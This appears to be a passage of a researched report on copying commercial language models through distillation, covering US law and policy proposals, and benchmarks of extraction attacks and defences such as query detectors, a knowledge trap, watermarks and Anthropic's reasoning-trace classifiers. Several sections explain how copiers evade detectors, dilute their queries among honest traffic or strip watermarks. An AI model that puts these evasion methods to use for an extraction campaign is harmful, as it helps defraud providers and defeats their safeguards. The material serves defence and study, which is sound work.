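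The criticism weakens the claim that training on someone else's work is theft in itself, though it doesn't cast doubt on whether the campaigns took place. Anthropic has argued in court and to the US Copyright Office that such training can be fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court agreed for lawfully obtained books, but ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. A similar distinction in the copying campaigns would make the false accounts easier to condemn than the training.

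### Terms of service and existing law

The major providers' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing one. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) considers contract law the most direct tool the providers have, but the terms bind only the customer who accepted them. A company that buys logs from a broker, or sends its queries through an intermediary, may not have broken any contract.

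Other American laws fit poorly too:

- Copyright requires a human author, so it does not protect answers written by a model.
- Trade secret law may protect a model's weights, but the provider gives its answers to anyone who pays.
- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a copier may have a valid account.

Tiwari suggests that trade secret law may offer a way to challenge distillation. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that using a bot to collect more than a person could might be improper. Courts would have to extend this reasoning to distillation and decide whether a copier can act improperly while staying within the provider's query limits.

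The typical copier Tiwari describes pays for access and uses valid accounts. But the campaigns in the 2026 reports often depended on false identities, and Anthropic says that resellers also used stolen payment cards and API keys. Prosecutors could pursue that kind of fraud without settling whether distillation is legal. However, the people who open the accounts may work for a reseller, so convicting them would not necessarily punish the company that trained on the answers.

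### Government measures and proposals

By late November 2026 the US government had issued warnings and offered companies help, but had not punished anyone for distillation. In the April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to copy American models, as ASIS International reported. The memo also previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the copiers accountable, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The September advisory recommends but does not require that providers look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers and share information with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information in the spring.

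The Department of Homeland Security has barred DeepSeek's technology from the systems of federal civilian agencies. That order limits who can use the resulting models but does not penalise copying.

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models without permission, and to consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April. It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, called on the government to pass it.

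Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Officials had not done so by November, according to a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

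On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on their seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Its 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported, and one group of them deals with penalties for illicit extraction. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or the administration acts on them.

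OpenAI called for legislation and tighter export controls the same day. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described OpenAI's post as a declaration of war in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The Chinese government had already promised "countermeasures" if the US government used the accusations to contain Chinese developers. Tiwari proposes a narrower law aimed at the method and scale of extraction. It would have to distinguish copiers from ordinary heavy users, and it would need separate rules for people who buy logs and send the provider no queries.

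## Limiting, detecting and proving extraction

A provider can defend against copying at every stage. It can reveal less in each answer, limit how many answers a suspected copier gets, make the answers less useful as training data, or mark them so that it can recognise a copy later. Most of these measures also make the service worse for honest customers, because they receive the same service as copiers until the provider can tell the two apart.

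### Revealing less

Withholding log-probabilities makes it more expensive to recover a model's last layer, but it does little against distillation because a student model can learn from the text alone. It mainly hurts customers who use the probabilities to gauge the model's confidence in an answer.

Hiding reasoning traces deprives copiers of better training material. Google's Gemini showed its traces at first but soon hid them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the likely reason was fear of distillation, and notes that prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini. Hiding the traces therefore also took a resource away from honest researchers, and it leaves customers with less information when an answer is wrong.

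How much protection this gives is uncertain. Copiers can still train on the summaries that many providers show, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that further reinforcement learning makes up for much of what the summaries leave out.

### Fewer queries, and accounts that belong together

A limit on each account does little against a copier with thousands of accounts. Raising the price for everyone is no better. Doubling the price would add about $48,500 to the cost of 800,000 long answers, which a large AI company can easily afford. It would also double every honest customer's bill.

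The provider can instead look for accounts that belong to the same campaign and limit or ban them as a group. Similar wording, shared payment methods and matching timing can connect accounts that look normal individually. Group bans can also harm honest customers, because some resellers mix honest customers' requests with a copier's, and a ban on the whole network cuts off both.

### Comparing incoming queries with ordinary traffic

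A copier's queries can look ordinary individually but unusual as a group. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built a detector on this idea. It needs past queries from honest users but no examples of attacks.

The detector first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar meanings close together. It then measures how much two batches of queries differ, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The similarity of two embeddings *x* and *y* is

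*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The setting *σ* determines how quickly it falls, and the detector averages the results for four values of *σ*. For a batch of honest queries *X* and an incoming batch *Y*,

MMD² = (average similarity within *X*) + (average similarity within *Y*) − 2 × (average similarity between *X* and *Y*)

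Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other. If the incoming queries are also honest, all three averages should be about 0.60, so the result is about 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. If the incoming queries come from a copier working through medical questions, their average similarity might be 0.70 to each other and 0.55 to the honest batch, which gives 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20.

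To set the threshold, the provider compares 1,000 pairs of honest batches and takes the value that 95% of the results fall below. It then collects a window of 1,500 incoming queries, compares it with 20 random honest batches and averages the results. If the average is above the threshold, the provider treats the whole window as suspicious.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, and mixed the two to imitate an attacker hiding in ordinary traffic. The table compares the detector with the strongest of six older methods, which uses Mahalanobis distance.

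| Copier's share of the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (all honest) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older method caught more of the most diluted attacks but flagged one honest window in seven. MMD flagged far fewer honest windows than the 5% that a 95th-percentile threshold would suggest, probably because each window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

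The detector needs a lot of traffic to find an attack mixed with ordinary queries. In a smaller test on five of the pairings, with attack queries making up 5% of each window, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100. The average account in Anthropic's February case had about 670 exchanges, so the provider would have to pool several accounts to fill a 1,500-query window. If it pools unrelated customers, the copier's share of the queries may fall well below 5%.

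The stock of honest queries also has to be free of attack queries. When attack queries made up 1% of the stock, the detector caught 31.0% of the 5% mixtures, about half as many as with a clean stock. When they made up 5% of the stock, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows. A provider that has hosted an undetected campaign for months could have a contaminated stock.

In one test, Liu, Guo and Dong had the copier choose queries to avoid detection. The detection rate for the 5% mixtures fell from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the method, but stayed at 100% for mixtures of 10% or more. Evasion also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%.

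These false-alarm figures are probably too low for monitoring single customers. The windows of normal traffic were random samples from a collection of normal queries, so they resembled the rest of that collection. A real customer may send only invoices or contracts all day. That traffic also differs from the average, and the detector cannot distinguish harmless differences from those caused by extraction.

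### When a copier's queries look ordinary

An October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran the same tests on this detector and nine other defences. Two of the detector's designers, Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong, also worked on the benchmark. It first compared six attacks, each of which made 1,000 queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the student.

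| Attack | What distinguishes it | Student's accuracy | Similarity to the original's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains on answers to a fixed set of questions | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Trains the student to prefer the original's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Uses question templates and keeps only the core of each answer | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Starts from a few questions and asks follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 |
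| LoRD | Repeatedly compares the student's attempts with the original's answers | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Trains the student against a model that tries to spot its answers | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Accuracy is the average over six public tests. Similarity compares the meaning of two answers to the same prompt, and higher values mean closer matches. Model Leeching shows that the two measures can diverge, since its student solved as many problems as any other but wrote very different answers. GAD's student was the best at school maths, but on average more than half the four-word sequences in its answers were repeats.

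The results do not include the student's accuracy before copying, and students trained on only 100 answers scored about the same. The Llama student may therefore have learned little from the larger model, so these attacks are a poor guide to what a well-funded copier could gain. The defence tests used different models: a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the original and a 7-billion-parameter one as the student. No defence was tested against more than three of the six attacks.

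Liu and colleagues tested three query detectors on batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT, an older method, each caught all 20 batches from QEDKS, whose templates and follow-ups are distinctive. Against SeqKD, which draws mostly on real users' chat messages, MMD caught none of the 20 batches and SEAT caught one. The third detector, PRADA, caught one SeqKD batch and no QEDKS batches, and it wrongly flagged one of the four honest batches. MMD and SEAT flagged none of the honest batches, but four is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

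MMD likely failed because honest people had written most of the SeqKD queries, which made them resemble honest ones. The small batches may have hurt MMD, but they probably don't explain its failure, since windows of 100 queries were enough in the June tests when nearly all the queries came from the attacker.

### The limit on watching queries

Better detectors may stop more of these attacks, but there is a theoretical limit. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies defences that watch a customer's queries and decide whether to keep answering. Ideally, such a defence would leave honest customers alone (completeness) and stop anyone who would otherwise extract the model (soundness). Karchmer proves that, if a cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient defence of this kind can do both for every model that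 a decision tree of reasonable (polynomial) size can represent.

The assumption is that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, they report whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but sometimes deliberately give the wrong answer. Cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently find the secret positions, or even distinguish the reports from coin tosses. Karchmer assumes a strong version, in which the problem is hard even for attackers with far more computing time than "efficient" normally allows.

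An extractor can use the same kind of secret to disguise its queries so that they look like honest ones to an efficient observer. Because it knows the secret, the extractor can still learn the model from the answers. A provider could stop such queries only by refusing honest customers as well.

The theorem does not apply directly to a commercial language model. It assumes that honest queries follow a simple mathematical distribution, such as random strings of bits, and nobody has shown that a language model can be extracted with queries like these. "Efficient" extraction could also take very many queries. Providers can use evidence unavailable to Karchmer's defences, such as payment details, and can alter the model's answers. The theorem shows that watching queries cannot guarantee detection in general, but a particular detector may still work against real copiers.

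### Answers that teach a student less

If a provider can't reliably pick out copiers, it can try to make its answers less useful to them. The benchmark tested three such methods. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) uses a stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which tokens would be most harmful to train on, then makes those tokens somewhat more likely. DOGe retrains the original model's last layer so that its answers mislead models trained on them. Trace Rewriting uses a language model to rewrite each answer before the customer receives it.

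The table shows how each defence changed the student's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Attack | Accuracy without a defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

ADS noticeably reduced accuracy for one attack and slightly raised it for another. Only Trace Rewriting lowered all three scores, each by less than a point. Liu and colleagues used one random seed for the extractions, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

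The obvious objection to altering everybody's answers is that it harms honest users, which the benchmark does not measure. Dai and Dong measured this harm for an older method that adds noise to outputs. Honest users lost 2.1% in accuracy, while the copies' average agreement with the original fell only from 44.0% to 42.6%. On one set of financial questions, agreement rose by more than five percentage points. A provider could alter answers only for suspected copiers, as the US security agencies recommend, but it would then depend again on detectors to identify them.

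### A trap made of true but useless facts

Dai and Dong's own defence, Knowledge Trap, leaves the original answers intact and tries to waste the copier's queries. It baits the copier with facts that are correct but no longer useful, such as facts about humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. A copier that uses its queries on medical history learns little that helps with modern medicine.

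To make the bait, Dai and Dong had Gemini 2.5 Flash propose obsolete or marginal topics in each field. They removed topics that overlapped with the test questions and any that raised a trial student's score by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They linked the remaining topics into a network. In medicine and finance it had 1,500 topics, and the answer about each one mentioned three others.

The provider gives each query a suspicion score, which rises for longer questions, for words such as "define" and "explain", and as a session goes on. Once the score passes 0.6, the provider adds a sentence to the normal answer that mentions one of the bait topics. A copier that builds its next questions from previous answers will probably ask about that topic, and the reply leads to three more topics. In a test with 200 queries, about 90% of those sent after detection were about bait topics.

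The effect on the copy was much smaller. The table gives average results over five tests in medicine, finance and law after 500 queries to GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Copy's agreement with the original | Accuracy lost by honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| PRADA (query detection) | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| DRW (watermark) | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Output noise | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| HoneypotNet (an earlier trap) | 42.4% | 1.5% |
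| Knowledge Trap | 37.8% | 0.0% |

Knowledge Trap did best, with an average drop of 6.2 percentage points. On one set of medical questions, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. Most of the copier's queries were wasted, yet the loss was modest, probably because the student could already answer many of the questions. The gap grew to 11.3 points with 1,000 queries but shrank to 8.1 with 2,000, as the copier began to run out of bait. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives agreement of both 54.1% and 43.1% for what appears to be the same medical setting.

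The trap flagged none of 8,242 honest queries, but these were test questions rather than real customers' conversations. Among simulated heavy users who asked for many definitions or sent long technical questions, 5% of scores could be 0.57 or higher, just below the threshold of 0.6. A medical student whose score crossed the threshold would start to get answers with odd remarks about ancient medicine. The score also depends on the total number of queries the copier plans to make, which a real provider would not know.

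The trap's larger weakness is that it works only on copiers who follow up on the model's answers. It had almost no effect on those who worked through a fixed list of prompts, which is how many distillation data sets are made. Against the copiers it was designed for, the most successful evasion reduced its effect on the medical questions from 8.2 points to 1.1. Suspicion builds up only within a single session, so Dai and Dong suggest adding it up across sessions or accounts, though they warn that this could raise the number of false alarms.

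### Marks that should survive training

Some defences help a provider prove copying afterwards rather than prevent it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. If a student model learns the pattern from that text, the provider can test a suspect model for it. Unlike a query detector, a watermark could expose a company that bought its training data from a log broker, because the pattern stays in the text when it is resold.

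The benchmark includes a method called Radioactivity, which shows how this works. At each step, a secret key and the preceding few tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the provider adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. This multiplies their odds by e² ≈ 7.4. If the model had no preference between tokens, it would choose a favoured one about

(0.25 × 7.4) / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) ≈ 71%

of the time instead of 25%. Real text moves less, because often only a few tokens make sense. A student trained on such text should pick favoured tokens slightly more often than chance, and someone with the key can count them.

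The count gives a *p*-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong in a model that never learned the watermark. A small *p*-value is evidence of copying. Liu and colleagues tested student models trained on watermarked answers and, for comparison, others trained on unmarked ones.

| Attack | *p*-value, unmarked answers | *p*-value, marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
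| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

For SeqKD, the test found no convincing evidence of the mark. For SODA, it found stronger evidence of the mark in the student trained on unmarked answers than in the one trained on marked answers. The QEDKS result is the most worrying, because a provider that relied on this test could accuse an innocent developer with great confidence. The *p*-value for the student trained on marked answers would look like overwhelming proof on its own, but the student that had never seen a marked answer produced nearly the same value.

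Two other marking methods, ADFP and GINSEW, did no better. ADFP detected no mark in the SeqKD and SODA students and almost none in the QEDKS one. GINSEW's signal rose for QEDKS, but every reading was around 10⁻²⁰ or less. The marks barely changed the students' accuracy, so they didn't prevent copying, and they didn't reliably identify it either.

The tenth defence, DuFFin, needs no mark. It measures how often the original and a suspect model give the same answers to the same questions. The three copies scored 0.252, 0.254 and 0.467, while four models not copied from the original scored between 0.278 and 0.705. A randomly chosen copy would score higher than a randomly chosen model from the other group only 16.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The highest score belonged to a smaller official model from the same Qwen family as the original, so DuFFin may have detected a shared developer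 rather than copying.

Liu and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, meant to remove a watermark from the answers before the student trains on them. Both weakened Radioactivity's signal, which was already too weak to prove anything. One lowered the student's accuracy by up to 3.6 points and the other by between 5 and 11 points, and both made its answers much less similar to the original model's. Watermarks could therefore do some good if copiers damaged their own data by removing them, but copiers who knew how poorly these marks survive training would have no reason to remove them.

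All these results come from students trained on 1,000 answers, and a mark might be easier to detect after training on millions. More marked data would not fix the error on the QEDKS student, which was wrongly flagged despite being trained without marked answers.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Few academic tests show what happens when a provider combines defences and uses its own account data. The closest substitute is Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), which describes "early evidence" that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

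The first group of measures restricts where Claude's reasoning can go. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three changes:

- With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can no longer edit certain earlier parts of a conversation.
- Older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read reasoning traces from the newer ones.
- With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the resulting trace.

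Anthropic also trained two classifiers to block requests that try, directly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Internal and external testers looked for ways around the classifiers, and Anthropic closed the gaps they found. Anthropic also links signals from different accounts and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that persistent abusers face usage caps.

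Anthropic puts "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" at 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to The Straits Times. This figure excludes the visible answers that copiers still collect, and it does not measure how good their models are. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so an unnoticed campaign would make the measures look more effective than they are. KultureGeek points out that copiers may also have moved to other providers.

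Even a reduction of this size could leave copiers with plenty of training data. If the same reduction applied to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over the summer, 1.5 million to 15 million would remain, which is more than DeepSeek used to train its student models.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and no outside body has audited them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold against new methods. The reduction is still the largest anyone has claimed for a commercial service, and the measures address a weakness that outside researchers demonstrated in July.

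The new restrictions forced several honest developers to change their software. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, even though the customer receives no answer. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but it also applies to innocent customers. Anthropic has also given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the earlier illustrative prices of $3 to $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $3 million to $15 million.

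### What an error rate of 0.1% means

Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%. This probably means that they wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 honest requests, although the press reports do not specify what the figure is a percentage of. The effect of such a low rate depends on how many requests are honest.

Let *q* be the share of requests that are extraction attempts, *t* the share of those attempts that the filter catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. Honest customers' share of all blocked requests is

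*f*(1 − *q*) / (*f*(1 − *q*) + *tq*)

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and its filter catches 95% of extraction attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. The request volume is invented, and 0.1% is the upper limit of Anthropic's claim.

| Extraction attempts | Attempts blocked per day | Honest requests blocked per day | Honest share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
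| 1 in 100 | 950,000 | 99,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 99,900 | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,990 | 91% |

The filter blocks about 100,000 honest requests a day in every row. When extraction attempts are rare, most of the requests it blocks are honest, so a single block is weak evidence against a customer, and banning an account for one would be unfair. Several blocks are stronger evidence if the errors are independent, but a customer whose ordinary work resembles extraction, such as a teacher who asks for every step of a solution, may trigger the same error repeatedly.

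Automated work raises the stakes further. If a software agent sends 200 requests to finish a task, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Error rates are also comparable only if they count the same thing. The MMD detector's 0.3% false-alarm rate is a share of windows, each containing 1,500 queries. A service receiving 100 million requests a day would have about 67,000 windows and 200 false alarms daily. Staff could review 200 alarms, but those alarms would place 300,000 honest requests under suspicion.

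### Why it can be worth raising the cost

None of these defences makes copying impossible, but they can still be useful if they make it slower or more expensive than the alternatives. Suppose a copier wants 800,000 long answers at the illustrative prices above, and the provider blocks some of the requests but still charges for their prompts. The table assumes that each account sends 670 requests before the copier has to replace it, which was the average in Anthropic's February case.

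| Share of requests blocked | Requests needed | Cost of queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | About $48,500 | About 1,200 |
| 90% | 8 million | About $53,000 | About 12,000 |
| 99% | 80 million | About $96,000 | About 119,000 |

Charging for blocked prompts adds little to the cost of extraction, because prompts are short and cheap. Even when the provider blocks 99% of requests, the bill only doubles. But the number of accounts needed grows a hundredfold, and each new account needs an identity and a means of payment that the provider can link to other accounts. Faster bans raise the number further. For a well-funded company, getting these accounts is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the price of the answers.

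Delaying a copier is useful in itself because the newest models lead open-weight ones by only a few months. If a copier needs four months instead of one to gather its data, some of what it learns may already be available in an open-weight model by the time it finishes. The delay also gives defenders more time to prepare.

Protecting one model shifts some of the harm from copying to other providers, because copiers can move to a less protected model, as Zhipu did after it gave up on Fable. A provider can protect its older models as well as its newest, but it needs its competitors' help to stop copiers from moving to theirs. Companies that buy transcripts face the extra cost only if fewer useful answers get into the transcripts.
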